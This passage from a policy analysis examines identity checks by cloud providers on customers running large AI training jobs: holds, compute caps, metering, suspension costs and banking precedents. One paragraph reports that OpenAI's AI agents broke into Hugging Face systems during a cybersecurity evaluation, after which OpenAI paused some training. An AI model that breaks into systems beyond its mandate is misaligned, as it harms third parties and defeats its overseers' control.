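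Replacing them can be difficult when supply is short. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a run on GPUs at cloud providers, with H100 rental prices up 40%. The firm's price history includes "Sold Out" entries for H100s in February, March and April 2026. A customer that lost 8,000 connected chips in one of those months might have waited weeks for an equivalent cluster or had to accept a smaller one.

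The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of language models trained on a newly built cluster. After the cluster opened to other users, each new job had to queue until enough machines were free, even if it only continued an interrupted run. Lablup's job used 60 of the cluster's 63 machines. If other users had taken four machines during a pause, the job couldn't have restarted on 60.

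Even when machines are available, reassigning them takes time. ByteDance needed 768 seconds to requeue a job on 16,384 GPUs and reallocate all its machines, compared with 65 seconds to restart it on the machines it already had. Cloud faults can add to the delay. In May 2025, customers in two US regions had trouble using their reservations or creating new machines for 8 hours and 42 minutes, according to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025). A customer coming out of a hold that day could have been unable to start despite having a valid reservation.

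Reservations also end on a fixed date. If the provider blocked the 30-day reservation of 8,000 H100s described earlier for ten days, the customer could perform only about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 8.2 × 10^24. A run that needed the full 30 days would stop with a third of the work undone, unless the customer could find another ten days on a similar cluster. An unfinished model may be worth much less than two-thirds of a finished one.

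### Mistaken suspensions of cloud accounts

Cloud providers sometimes suspend legitimate customers. On 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended the main account of Railway, a company that hosts other businesses' software. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Railway's account of the outage, says that Google restored access after about nine minutes, but the service stayed down. Railway's disks were not ready until 23:54, almost an hour and a half later. Its machines began to recover at 01:30, three hours after Google lifted the suspension, and the whole outage lasted about eight hours.

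Railway's own times are slightly inconsistent. Its monitoring raised the alarm at 22:10, ten minutes before the reported start of the suspension, so the account may have been blocked for longer than nine minutes. The sources also differ on how quickly Google responded. According to the report's timeline, Railway's account manager at Google was involved by 22:22, but TechRadar reports Railway's claim that Google took nearly an hour to engage.

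A developer in the middle of a training run would have faced similar delays. The developer couldn't have restarted without machines or a network, and its latest checkpoint might have been on one of the blocked disks. If customer A had got its chips back after 3 hours and 10 minutes, lost an hour of work, and needed an hour to restart, the interruption would have cost about $100,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. On that estimate, lifting the suspension after nine minutes would have saved customer A very little.

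The suspension also cut off Railway's workloads on AWS and on its own hardware, because they relied on a Google-hosted service to direct traffic to them. Within about an hour, none of Railway's customers could reach their applications. A developer that trains models and serves a chatbot from the same account could similarly lose both, which is a good reason to limit any hold to the training cluster.

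Railway's report gives no cost figure for the incident. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Railway customer that made an emergency move to Microsoft's Azure, so at least some of the cost fell on businesses that had no dealings with Google. InfoQ also notes that Google had not publicly explained why it suspended the account. The same automated action affected many other accounts, and Google contacted none of the account holders beforehand.

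This case shows that an automated system can cut off a legitimate customer and that the damage can last long after the provider admits its mistake. One case can't establish how often this happens, and the published accounts don't link the cutoff to an identity check. Estimating the average cost of a false alarm would require the error rate of a real verification system.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

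OpenAI provides the clearest recent example of a large developer stopping its own training. During a cybersecurity evaluation, its AI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused certain frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its security. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August.

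OpenAI evidently thought it could stop and restart work of this kind, but the episode is weak evidence of what a provider's hold would cost. OpenAI chose when to stop and had time to prepare. It continued some smaller training and research, so some of the chips may have been doing other useful work. It's also unclear how far the restarted run had progressed before the pause. OpenAI's earlier post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), calls what seems to be the same run "planned", so it might not have started before the pause at all.

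OpenAI said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Those costs include a lot of engineering work, and the company didn't give a separate figure for the pause. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate of $4 million to $15 million, but that covers the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in. If customer A left its chips idle for two weeks, it would lose $6.7 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. OpenAI's clusters are probably much larger than customer A's, but their size doesn't show how many chips it left idle.

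### Who pays for blocked capacity

Customers normally pay for reserved chips whether or not they use them, and AWS takes payment for Capacity Blocks in advance, according to IntuitionLabs. SemiAnalysis reports that customers typically pay 25% in advance on contracts of three months or more.

Under these rules, the customer initially bears the cost of a hold. A customer with 2,048 H100s in Capacity Blocks would already have paid about $2.9 million for ten blocked days and would have to ask for it back. But the rules deal with customers that choose to leave their machines idle. When the provider blocks the machines, the customer's right to a refund depends on its contract's suspension terms and possibly on whether the law required the hold.

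Who pays for the idle hours affects how providers behave. If the customer pays, the provider loses nothing by taking ten days over a check it could finish in three. If the provider must refund those hours, it has a reason to check customers early and hire enough staff to finish quickly. It also has a reason to avoid holding its largest customers, since a mistaken ten-day hold on customer A would cost it $4.8 million in refunds.

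A regulator could make customers pay for delays they cause, for example by failing to send ownership documents, and make providers pay for the rest. A provider might prefer to add the lost days to the end of the reservation. That would give the customer back its chip-hours without a refund, but only if the provider hadn't promised the machines to someone else for those days.

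## Holding, capping or continuing service during verification

While an enhanced check is unfinished, a provider can stop the customer's training run or let it continue without limits. It can also refuse new orders, limit how many chips the customer runs, or limit the customer's total compute use. These measures differ in how they affect the current job and in how much compute the customer can use before the check ends.

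### Six possible responses

The mildest response is for the provider to refuse new reservations, extensions and requests for more quota while letting the current job continue. But the customer keeps its existing quota. If customer A had unused quota for another 8,000 H100s, it could double its cluster on the day the check began.

A freeze prevents this by limiting the customer to the number of chips it is already running. The provider lowers the quota to match and postpones any reservation that hasn't started. It should still replace machines that fail, or the job may stop. A freeze lets the current job continue, but it limits only the rate of computation, so the customer can still cross the tier's threshold.

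The provider could also reduce the customer's capacity. This usually halts the whole job, and the developer has to restart it from a checkpoint on a smaller cluster. The provider would set the reduced capacity by dividing the compute left below the tier by the length of the check. Suppose a ten-day check begins when customer A has used 80% of a 10^25 FLOP tier. Customer A could keep about 5,850 of its 8,000 chips without crossing the tier during the check. In the same position, customer B could keep only about 2,300 of its 100,000 chips, which would in effect end the run.

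A ceiling on total compute lets the job run at full speed until the customer reaches a set amount, such as the tier itself, and then stops it. For customer A, this is better than a reduction because the job runs undisturbed for the first 7.3 days, and the total compute over ten days is about the same. If the provider finishes the check by then, the customer loses nothing. For a reserved cluster, the provider can convert the ceiling into a shut-off time, so the customer won't overshoot even if billing data arrives late.

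A hold stops the job at once, while monitored continuation lets it run without a limit as the provider watches for trouble. Egan and Heim list possible warning signs, including use that doesn't fit the customer's stated purpose and large flows of data to or from a country of concern. Monitoring does not slow the customer's use of compute, so it helps only if the provider is ready to act on what it sees.

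The table shows each customer's total at the end of the ten-day check, as a percentage of the tier. The author calculated the figures, assuming that neither customer adds chips and ignoring time lost to restarts.

| Response | Current job | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new capacity | Continues | 107% | 944% |
| Freeze capacity | Continues at the same size | 107% | 944% |
| Halve capacity | Stops, then restarts on fewer chips | 94% | 512% |
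| Ceiling at the tier | Continues, then stops at the tier | 100% | 100% |
| Hold | Stops at once | 80% | 80% |
| Monitored continuation | Continues | 107% | 944% |

Customer B would reach the cap after 5.6 hours and then wait almost ten days, so for customers who use compute very quickly, a cap is hardly less disruptive than a hold.

### What the proposals would do

Egan and Heim propose that the provider end a customer's access if the customer reaches the threshold without completing verification. The job could run until then, so the rule resembles a cap set at the threshold. Under a cap, though, the customer could resume once verified. Egan and Heim don't say whether a customer that lost access could get it back, or how much notice it would receive. They also treat a customer that hides its owners the same as one whose provider is slow to complete the check.

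These gaps are probably there because the passage is a short one in an appendix. Elsewhere, Egan and Heim want regulators to have flexible tools, including the power to make a provider "pause or cease" service to an entity that has violated the scheme. Read literally, their proposal could end access for a customer whose document is late but only pause it for a proven violator.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would also deny unverified users compute above the threshold. But it aims to make a worldwide halt to dangerous training possible, so it could limit access to users that are both verified and approved. A customer with faultless ownership records might still have to stop if regulators had not approved its project. Penalties for non-compliance would range from fines to criminal prosecution. The paper also proposes chips that enforce a FLOP ceiling themselves, without relying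 on a provider's meters, but it concedes that mechanisms requiring modified hardware may not be ready to deploy.

Heim and colleagues describe a wider range of responses. A provider could slow a customer's access or limit certain workloads until regulators gave approval, much as a bank flags a payment for review. If it found a violation, it could cut off the customer, switch off one workload, reduce the customer's compute or impose a fine.

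Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as highly feasible because providers already do it, but they say providers can't currently act against a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. To stop a training run without shutting down the customer's chatbot, a provider would therefore need the customer to run the two on separate clusters.

### Unverified accounts in the Commerce proposal

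The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal left the choice mostly to providers. According to AGORA's copy of the text, section 7.302(d)(3) would have required each provider to write procedures for customers it couldn't identify, covering when to refuse an account, how a customer could use one while the provider tried to verify their identity, and when to close it. The section suggested restricted permissions or enhanced monitoring during verification, so a provider could have adopted almost any of the six responses.

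The section was lenient even after verification failed. A provider could have closed the account or kept it open with additional monitoring.

Section 7.304 would have required each provider to tell Commerce every year how many foreign customers' accounts it had not verified. For each account, the provider would have given the date it set up the account, its plan and timeline for verifying the customer, and the date it would close the account if it still couldn't verify them. It would also have explained how it would stop those customers from opening new accounts. A provider could therefore not have left an unverified account open without setting a closing date, although it could have chosen a distant one.

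Annual reports are too infrequent to control a training run, since Customer A can perform almost 10^26 FLOP in a year, or ten times the tier. The section also called for dates and numbers of accounts but not for compute use. A large customer would have looked much like a small one in the report unless the provider mentioned its size in the other account information.

The proposal had a more definite procedure for foreign resellers. If a reseller seemed to be breaking the reporting rules for large training runs, the provider had to notify it and request evidence of compliance. If later evidence showed that the reseller had not fixed the problem, the provider had to suspend service and could restore it only after receiving adequate assurances. The same sequence could work for ordinary customers, but suspending a reseller would also stop the jobs of customers who had done nothing wrong.

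### How financial rules treat the waiting period

The Commerce proposal closely resembles the identification rule for US banks, but the bank rule allows more time. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a bank must collect a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account. It can verify the customer's identity within "a reasonable time" afterwards. Like the Commerce proposal, the rule lets the bank decide how the customer may use the account in the meantime and when to close it if verification fails.

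The bank rule also makes an exception for customers who have applied for a taxpayer number but not yet received it. The bank can open an account for them, but it must confirm that the customer filed the application and then obtain the number within a reasonable period. A compute provider could likewise accept proof that a customer had requested a document from a company registry and let the customer's job continue while the registry processed the request.

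The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, is stricter about late verification. Under its standard, which its Caribbean counterpart (CFATF) reproduces in *Recommendation 10*, banks should normally verify customers and their owners before or while establishing the relationship. Countries may let banks finish verification later if the banks manage the risks, finish as soon as reasonably practicable, and need the delay to avoid interrupting normal business. Securities trading is one example, because a firm may have to trade before the market moves.

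This exception fits a training run already in progress fairly well, but not a cluster that hasn't started, since the provider can check the customer before giving access to the chips. FATF also expects banks to limit the number, type or size of an unverified customer's transactions and to monitor large or complex ones. For compute, the closest equivalent is a cap on usage combined with monitoring.

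UK law provides a model for a hold with a deadline. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank that suspects a payment involves criminal property can report it and ask the National Crime Agency for consent to proceed. The bank may go ahead if the agency doesn't refuse within seven working days. If the agency refuses, the bank must generally wait another 31 days, which a court can extend, while investigators decide whether to try to freeze the money.

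This procedure is meant for suspected crime, so it would be excessive for a missing document. Its most useful feature for cloud computing is that the hold expires unless someone acts. But seven working days usually means at least nine calendar days, and a hold that long would cost customer A nearly as much as the $4.8 million ten-day hold.

| Rule or proposal | When verification is due | Service in the meantime | If verification fails |
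|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rule | Within a reasonable time after opening | On terms the bank sets | The bank decides when to close the account |
| FATF standard | Before or at the start, with limited exceptions | Limited and monitored | The bank ends the relationship and considers reporting the customer |
| Commerce proposal | Normally before the account opens | On terms the provider sets | The provider closes the account or keeps monitoring it |
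| Egan and Heim | By the compute threshold | Continues | The provider ends access |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | By the compute threshold | Continues below the threshold | The provider denies compute above the threshold |

### Why compute is different from money

When a bank freezes a payment, the delay can be expensive, but the money stays where it is. The bank releases it if the customer turns out to be legitimate, and a court may be able to confiscate it if not. Banks and police sometimes recover money even after a payment has gone through.

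The best argument for stopping an unverified customer early is that the provider can't recover compute once the customer has used it. Refunding the bill or closing the account won't undo the training.

Chip-hours left idle during a hold can't be recovered. Even if the provider adds the lost days to the end of a legitimate customer's reservation, the model will be late. The financial precedents can't settle whether to hold a training run, because a held payment remains available for whoever turns out to be entitled to it.

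Partial limits also work less well for compute than for banking. A bank customer restricted to small payments can still pay its staff and suppliers, but a developer restricted to a tenth of its cluster may be unable to continue its training run at all.

Stopping a training run could also alert the customer to an investigation, because the customer would notice. CFATF warns of the same risk when banks ask identity questions. A bank that reasonably believes its questions would alert a suspect may skip them and report its suspicion instead. If investigators wanted to avoid alerting a compute customer, the provider would have to let the run continue, and the customer would go on accumulating compute.

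### Should a hold be the default?

The main argument for holding service by default is that it gives both the customer and the provider a reason to finish the check. A customer whose chips are idle will look for the missing document immediately. If service continues, the customer has no such reason to hurry, and the provider keeps earning money, which for customer A is $480,000 a day at $2.50 per chip-hour. Weak enforcement has undermined similar rules before. Egan and Heim note that US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and compliance was low. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985.

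The case against a default hold is that it may mostly hurt legitimate customers. Let q be the probability that a held customer is one the rule is meant to exclude, H the cost of holding a legitimate customer, and D the harm that a hold prevents when the customer is not legitimate. A hold is worthwhile on average if

qD > (1 − q)H.

For customer A, H is $4.8 million. If one held customer in 100 is illegitimate, D has to exceed about $475 million to justify the hold. That threshold falls to about $43 million if one in ten is illegitimate, and to $4.8 million if half are. These probabilities are invented, and a real estimate would need data from a working verification system.

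D includes only the harm from compute used during the check. In ten days, customer A would add compute equal to about a quarter of the tier, and customer B would add more than eight times the tier. D is therefore probably much larger for customer B, but H is also much larger, at about $88 million.

The formula also shows why a single default for every unfinished check would work badly. A late certificate and a forged passport both leave a check incomplete, but q is far higher for the forged passport.

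### Missing documents

Suppose a customer has identified its owners, appears on no sanctions list and is waiting for one certificate from a foreign registry. The missing certificate is weak evidence of wrongdoing. The provider could let the job continue but cap the customer's capacity at its current tier. The customer would then have a week to produce the certificate before losing any training time.

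If the customer ignores repeated requests, the provider has more reason for suspicion. Egan and Heim suggest that a company whose source of funding is unclear might have to explain it or lose access. A deadline would help the provider tell a slow customer from an evasive one, and once it passed, the provider could lower the customer's compute cap or stop the job.

### Sanctions matches

A possible match on a sanctions list is often just a shared name. The provider can compare dates of birth, nationalities and addresses, which Egan and Heim would have it collect anyway. A freeze is reasonable for the few hours this should take. In that time, customer A would use only a small fraction of the tier. The same delay would matter more for customer B, so the provider might stop its job if the match looked strong.

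If the match is correct, the provider's duty depends on which list the customer is on. US companies generally may not do business with anyone on the Treasury Department's main sanctions list, so the provider has to stop service however little compute the customer has used. The Commerce Department's Entity List mainly restricts exports. Egan and Heim recommended changing the export rules so that providers would need a licence to supply listed companies with compute above the threshold. Without such a rule, a provider serving a listed company from a US data centre might have to rely on its contract to stop the job.

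### False identities

The case for an immediate hold is strongest when the provider has good evidence that a customer has lied about its identity, such as forged incorporation papers or an invented director. A difference in how two registries spell a foreign name is not enough. Because a mistaken hold is expensive, a second employee should review the evidence before the provider acts.

The provider should stop service to these customers without warning and block access to their storage so that they can't copy out a checkpoint, but it shouldn't delete anything. A customer stopped by mistake can then resume from the saved checkpoint, and investigators may want the files if the stop was justified.

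Heim and colleagues argue that verification and enforcement should stay separate. Providers may have to act on outside information, such as law enforcement intelligence, and a violation they discover themselves may call for a milder response than cutting off service. An automated system could flag a suspicious document without being able to stop a cluster.

### Notice and the final checkpoint

The Code of Federal Regulations requires banks to tell customers about identity checks before they open an account. A compute provider would need to go further, because a customer planning a training run has to know when the provider might stop it. The contract could state the tier, the documents the provider needs and what happens if the check is unfinished when the customer reaches the tier.

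When the check begins, the provider should tell the customer which documents are missing and when the customer will reach the ceiling at its current rate of use. The deadline for sending the documents has to leave the provider time to read them before then. If customer A has 7.3 days left, a deadline on the seventh day is too late because the provider would have only 0.3 days to read them.

The provider should then warn the customer again shortly before the ceiling takes effect, so that the customer can save a final checkpoint. Saving takes little time, but that time should come before the ceiling, not be added after it. An extra hour would take customer A only 0.1% past the tier but customer B 3.6% past it. After stopping the chips, the provider should leave the customer's storage accessible unless it suspects fraud. The customer could then take its checkpoint to another provider, which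 would have to run its own check.

Providers' standard contracts already let them suspend customers. In 2024, AWS's terms let it suspend an account immediately upon notice if, for example, the account's use posed a security risk or might be unlawful. The customer still owed any fees it incurred during the suspension. Google Cloud normally gave customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy but could suspend them at once in some circumstances, such as when the law required it. A customer renting 8,000 chips would probably negotiate its own terms, and it should ask for a clause on unfinished identity checks, since a general right to suspend may give it no time to save its work.

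### Appeals

Section 7.302(d)(3) would have required providers to have procedures for "account management or redress" when they couldn't verify a customer, but it set no deadline and didn't specify who should hear a complaint. The Commerce proposal gave more detailed rights to providers and others facing penalties. They would have had 30 days to contest a proposed penalty, and the department would have had another 30 to decide.

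That timetable would be useless to a customer in the middle of a training run. Customer A needs only 37 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a 60-day appeal could outlast the run. An appeal against a hold would need an answer within a day or two, from someone who didn't order the hold. The reviewer should also be able to restore service under a ceiling while considering the evidence.

Some customers won't be able to argue their case properly because the provider can't tell them why it stopped their job. CFATF notes that staff in finance are not allowed to disclose that they are reporting a suspicious transaction. If similar rules applied to compute, a regulator with access to the report might have to hear the appeal.

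### When the provider causes the delay

A customer that has sent everything the provider asked for should not lose its training run because the compliance department has a backlog. The provider could raise the customer's compute ceiling until it finishes its checks, but if it can do this indefinitely, it can ignore the tier and would earn money by doing so.

The rules could allow a single extension of fixed size and require the regulator's approval for any more. The extension should be measured in FLOP, because customers can use very different amounts of computation in the same number of days. Three more days would let customer A use another 8% of the tier, while customer B could use 2.6 times the whole tier. An extension of 5% of the tier would give customer A almost two days but customer B less than an hour and a half. That is too short to cover a provider's own delays, so a provider serving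 customers as fast as B would have to finish the check before the run.

Penalties could discourage providers from delaying on purpose. Under the Commerce proposal, the maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. If regulators treated ten days of service to customer A as the transaction, the provider could have faced a penalty of $9.6 million for sales of $4.8 million. However, the proposal did not make slowness itself an offence. Large penalties could also lead providers to stop serving legitimate customers to protect themselves.

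Providers could shorten some delays by relying on one another's checks. The Code of Federal Regulations lets a bank rely on another regulated institution's identity check if this is reasonable and a contract requires the other institution to certify its programme every year. A compute provider with a backlog could similarly accept a competitor's recent check. This would spare the customer a second wait but also repeat any mistake the competitor made.

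## Combining a check before the run with metering during it

A late check hurts customers with very large clusters most, but these customers usually place orders well in advance. Those that an order-based check misses mostly use compute slowly. A provider can therefore start the check when a customer places an order, and use metering to cover customers who don't place one and any compute a customer adds later.

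### The scheme step by step

Egan and Heim outlined a combined approach in which providers check customers at the contract stage, monitor their use continuously and finish verification before that use reaches the threshold. They also suggest watching for purchases that exceed "the expected scope of the stated project", but they don't say how much compute a completed check covers. Heim and colleagues come closest to addressing this when they suggest that providers might pause a run whose total compute exceeds the limit set by its current approvals.

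The scheme below turns that suggestion into an approved allowance, which is the amount of compute and the period that a completed check covers. The author devised the allowance, the formulas and the limit on speed based on the preceding sections, and no provider has tried them.

1. Whenever a customer reserves or contracts for capacity, the provider adds up the customer's orders over six months, assuming full peak speed. If the total reaches the tier, the provider starts an enhanced check and releases the chips once it is complete.
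2. Approval sets an allowance of L FLOP, a maximum number of chips and an end date. A customer that hasn't had an enhanced check has an allowance equal to the tier.
3. The provider limits how many chips each customer can run, so that nobody can use up an allowance faster than the provider can complete a check.
4. The provider meters use against the allowance. It starts a new check when the recorded total reaches L − R(V + d + b), or sooner if the customer places an order that would take it past L.
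5. If the new check is unfinished when the customer reaches L, the provider applies the response set out in the contract, normally a ceiling with notice.
6. A successful check sets a new allowance, and the provider returns to step 3.

Step 4 uses the earlier warning formula, with the allowance L in place of the tier. V is the verification time, d is the delay in the usage data, R is the highest rate the customer can reach without asking for more capacity, and b is an added buffer for slow replies.

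Step 3 follows from the same formula. A customer starting from zero can't run faster than L / (V + d + b). With a ten-day check, a one-day delay, a three-day buffer and a tier of 10^25 FLOP, the limit is about 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP a day, or 20,900 H100s at 40% utilisation. If the check took 30 days, the limit would fall to about 8,600 H100s.

A repeat check should be quicker than the first, because the provider already knows the owners and mainly has to ask whether the ownership, funding or purpose has changed. The examples below assume a repeat check takes three days.

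The allowance should cover the whole project, with some room for failed runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, finds that final training runs use only a small share of the research compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers. If the provider based the allowance on the final run alone, a customer could use it up on experiments before that run began.

### Four customers under three rules

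The comparison uses a tier of 10^25 FLOP, 40% utilisation and the check times above. Under the commitment-only rule, the provider checks customers whose reservations and contracts together reach the tier, and doesn't check them again. Under the usage-only rule, the provider starts the check based on metered use and stops the customer at the tier if the check isn't finished.

- Customer B, familiar from earlier sections, signs a contract for 100,000 fast chips 30 days before training.
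- Customer C rents 500 H100s on demand and adds 500 more every 30 days, raising its quota by the same amount each time.
- Customer D has an old, unused quota for 30,000 H100s. One day it starts training on all of them, assuming that so many are free.
- Customer E contracts for 8,000 H100s for a 60-day project and gets an allowance of 2 × 10^25 FLOP under the combined rule. On day 30 it decides to double the cluster.

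Days in the table count from the customer's first use of the chips.

| Customer | Commitment only | Usage only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: large advance contract | Check starts at signing and finishes 20 days before training. No interruption. | Check starts on day 1 and finishes on day 11, long after the tier. The job stops for almost ten days. | Same as commitment only. |
| C: gradual growth | No check. The customer crosses the tier on day 173. | Check starts on day 160 and finishes on day 170, before the tier. No interruption. | Same as usage only. |
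| D: unused quota | No check. The customer crosses the tier on day 10. | Check starts on day 1 and finishes on day 11, after the tier. The job stops for about 30 hours. | Check starts when the customer asks for more than 20,900 chips and finishes on day 10, before the tier. No interruption. |
| E: expanding project | Check finishes before training. The expansion gets no check. No interruption. | Check starts on day 24 and finishes on day 34, just after the tier. The job stops for about seven hours. | Check finishes before training, and a second one before the new chips arrive. No interruption. |

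Customers B and C each need only one of the two triggers, but not the same one.

Customer D shows why the scheme needs step 3. Metering alone would trigger the check a little over a day too late, and the quota request was made too long ago to help. Under the combined rule, customer D can start at once on 20,900 chips, which would take 14 days to reach the tier. The check takes ten days, after which the customer can move to the full 30,000 chips at a checkpoint. The job runs more slowly for those ten days, but that harms the customer much less than having the job stopped.

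If customer E's cluster had stayed the same size, the usage-only check would have finished three days before the customer reached the tier. Doubling the cluster on day 30 uses up those three days. Under the combined rule, the provider holds back only the new chips during the three-day repeat check, while the original 8,000 continue training. If customer E had instead run the same cluster for longer without a new order, the meter would have triggered a repeat check on about day 67, and the allowance would have lasted until day 73.

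The combined rule is hardest on a large customer that gives no notice. If customer B signed two days before it wanted to start, it would have to start eight days late. The rule also does nothing about a customer that splits its work among providers that don't share information.

### Do customers fall into two groups?

Metering during the run matters more if many customers end up near the tier. In 2023, Egan and Heim expected that very few would, because AI systems differ in compute by orders of magnitude, large runs are expensive, and only a few developers work at the frontier. If they were right, a check at the contract stage would catch almost every customer who mattered.

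The largest customers do fit this description. Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025. At $2.50 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, that sum would buy more than 200 times the tier's compute threshold.

Data on individual models don't show a gap below them, though. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used a database of notable models, which includes those that are highly cited, widely used or expensive to train. Of the models from 2023, 5 were within half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three) of the largest, 11 within one order and 17 within one and a half. Each half-order step down adds about the same number of models (5, 6 and 6). The largest model used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a tier of 10^25 would fall inside the second step. Another table in the paper has only four models above 10^25 FLOP by the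 end of 2023, which doesn't quite fit the count of 5 in the first step, but it doesn't show a gap either, with 15 models between 10^24 and 10^25.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) describes the distribution of models since 2010 as heavy-tailed, with a few at the frontier and many smaller ones. That is a single group that thins out towards the top, whereas Egan and Heim expected two groups with a gap between them.

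The crowding is clearest in a list of 33 models that Epoch AI thought had used at least 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. Of the 25 models with compute figures, nine are below 2 × 10^25 and only two are above 10^26. Epoch AI thought another 22 models had probably used less than 10^25 but couldn't rule out that they had reached it. It inferred some models' compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so even after a model has been trained, it is often unclear whether it crossed the threshold.

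A tier of 10^26 FLOP separated the groups better in 2025. The two models above it were estimated at 1.5 and 4.6 × 10^26, and the closest below was at 6.4 × 10^25. But training compute keeps growing. Kumar and Manning forecast 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 and 81 (90% range: 45 to 148) by the end of 2028. Epoch AI forecast about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, when it expects 10^26 to be average for a notable model. Both forecasts date from spring 2025 and mostly extrapolate past trends.

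A regulator could set the threshold for enhanced checks relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year within one order of magnitude of that run. This would keep the number of checks manageable, but many runs would still fall close to the threshold.

All these figures count models, but a provider deals with customers. Some developers train in their own data centres, and others train several models in one account. Data on how cloud spending varies between customers would be a better test. The likely corrections still don't support the view that customers fall into two groups, because experiments add to the compute used by customers with smaller final runs, bringing them closer to the tier, and the database misses many smaller models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, but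 only 156 counted as notable.

### Reinforcement learning and serving users

Egan and Heim excluded the compute that companies use to serve customers from their analysis, but a provider's meter includes it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, and that about half of the 2025 compute went to serving users. Even at 10% utilisation, that half of the capacity would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 33 hours.

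OpenAI would be far above the tier anyway. The two groups are harder to tell apart among smaller companies, which can reach the tier just by serving users, without training anything. Running about 1,600 H100s at 40% utilisation for six months would be enough, and a company whose product is gaining users will probably add them gradually, like customer C. There may be many such companies, since Epoch AI thinks most AI compute doesn't go to the leading labs.

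Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from scores on its attempts, could have a similar effect. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report for SemiAnalysis that the leading labs are now concentrating on scaling up this kind of training. A developer can apply it to an existing model in stages and continue as long as results improve, so the developer may not know how much compute it will use in total when it signs a contract.

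Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, describes a possible example. It reports that Cursor, which makes coding software, trained a new version of its model with 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the previous version, starting from the same base model. This later training reportedly used more compute than training the base model had. The report is second-hand, and Epoch AI warns that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning. If such growth is common, providers should expect more customers like E.

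Reinforcement learning also makes the meter less accurate. Epoch AI assumes 5–20% utilisation for it, compared with 15–35% for pre-training, the first and usually longest stage. A provider that assumed 40% utilisation when converting chip-hours to compute would overstate the compute used in a reinforcement learning run by a factor of two to eight, and might start a check months too early.

On this evidence, Egan and Heim were right about the extremes but wrong near 10^25 FLOP. Growth in serving and reinforcement learning weakens their expectation further, though the data don't show by how much. The scheme also needs to change to account for serving. If a company runs its chatbot on a separate cluster, that cluster's allowance could specify only a number of chips and an end date, so that a popular product doesn't keep using up a FLOP allowance and triggering new checks.

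### When an early check is worth its cost

An early check costs something even when nothing is wrong. Let n be the number of early checks the provider makes per customer that reaches the tier, including checks on customers that never do. Let c be the cost of one check and w the cost of making customers wait for their chips. Early checking then costs nc + w per customer that reaches the tier.

A late check also costs c, but it may interrupt a legitimate job or let the wrong customer train for a while. Let q be the share of customers reaching the tier that the rule aims to exclude, p the chance that a late check overruns, H the cost of the resulting interruption to a legitimate customer, and M the harm from compute that an excluded customer uses before the check ends. An early check is worth making when

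nc + w < c + (1 − q)pH + qM.

For customer B, the answer hardly depends on q or M. A late check is certain to overrun, and the resulting stop of almost ten days would cost about $87 million at $3.68 per chip-hour. Suppose each check costs an invented figure of $50,000 and the customer signs early enough that w is zero. Even if every customer were legitimate, the provider could make about 1,700 early checks for each customer like B before late checks became cheaper.

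This changes if customer B wants to start immediately. Leaving chips idle for ten days before a run costs about as much as leaving them idle for ten days during it, except that an interruption during the run adds the cost of restarting and of the lost work. The provider can reduce w by renting the chips to someone else while it completes the check.

The comparison is closer for customer A, with its 8,000 H100s. A usage warning set by time gives the provider long enough to finish most checks. If one in ten overran by three days, at a cost of $1.5 million each, the expected cost of interruption would be $150,000 per check. Leaving harm aside, early checks would be cheaper only if the provider ran fewer than four of them for each customer that reached the tier. That seems achievable for paid reservations, because customers have good reason to use what they have paid for, but not for quota requests.

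Catching customer C before the run would mean checking everyone who rents 500 chips on demand. If one in 50 of them eventually reached the tier, the extra checks would cost about $2.5 million per customer like C. A three-day overrun would cost customer C about $550,000, or $55,000 on average at the same one-in-ten rate. It therefore makes sense to wait for metering to trigger the check unless the expected harm, qM, is more than about $2.4 million.

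H is the easiest term to estimate, because chip prices are public and developers have measured how long restarts take. Providers could work out c and w from their own records. n depends on how many orders fall near the tier and how many of the customers placing them use what they order. Counts of published models give only a rough idea of these numbers. Estimating p would require records of how long enhanced checks on compute customers take.

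No reliable estimate of q or M exists. A working scheme could provide some evidence about q, but it would count only the customers it caught. M depends on what someone could do with a model trained on that much compute, and on whether the check would have exposed them. If a customer hides its owners well enough to pass the check, running it earlier prevents no harm.

These two unknowns could determine whether checking early is justified for customers like A. If the provider made ten early checks for each customer that reached the tier, the extra checks would cost $450,000, which is $300,000 more than the expected cost of interruption. To justify checking early, M would have to exceed $30 million if one such customer in 100 were illegitimate, or $300 million if one in 1,000 were.
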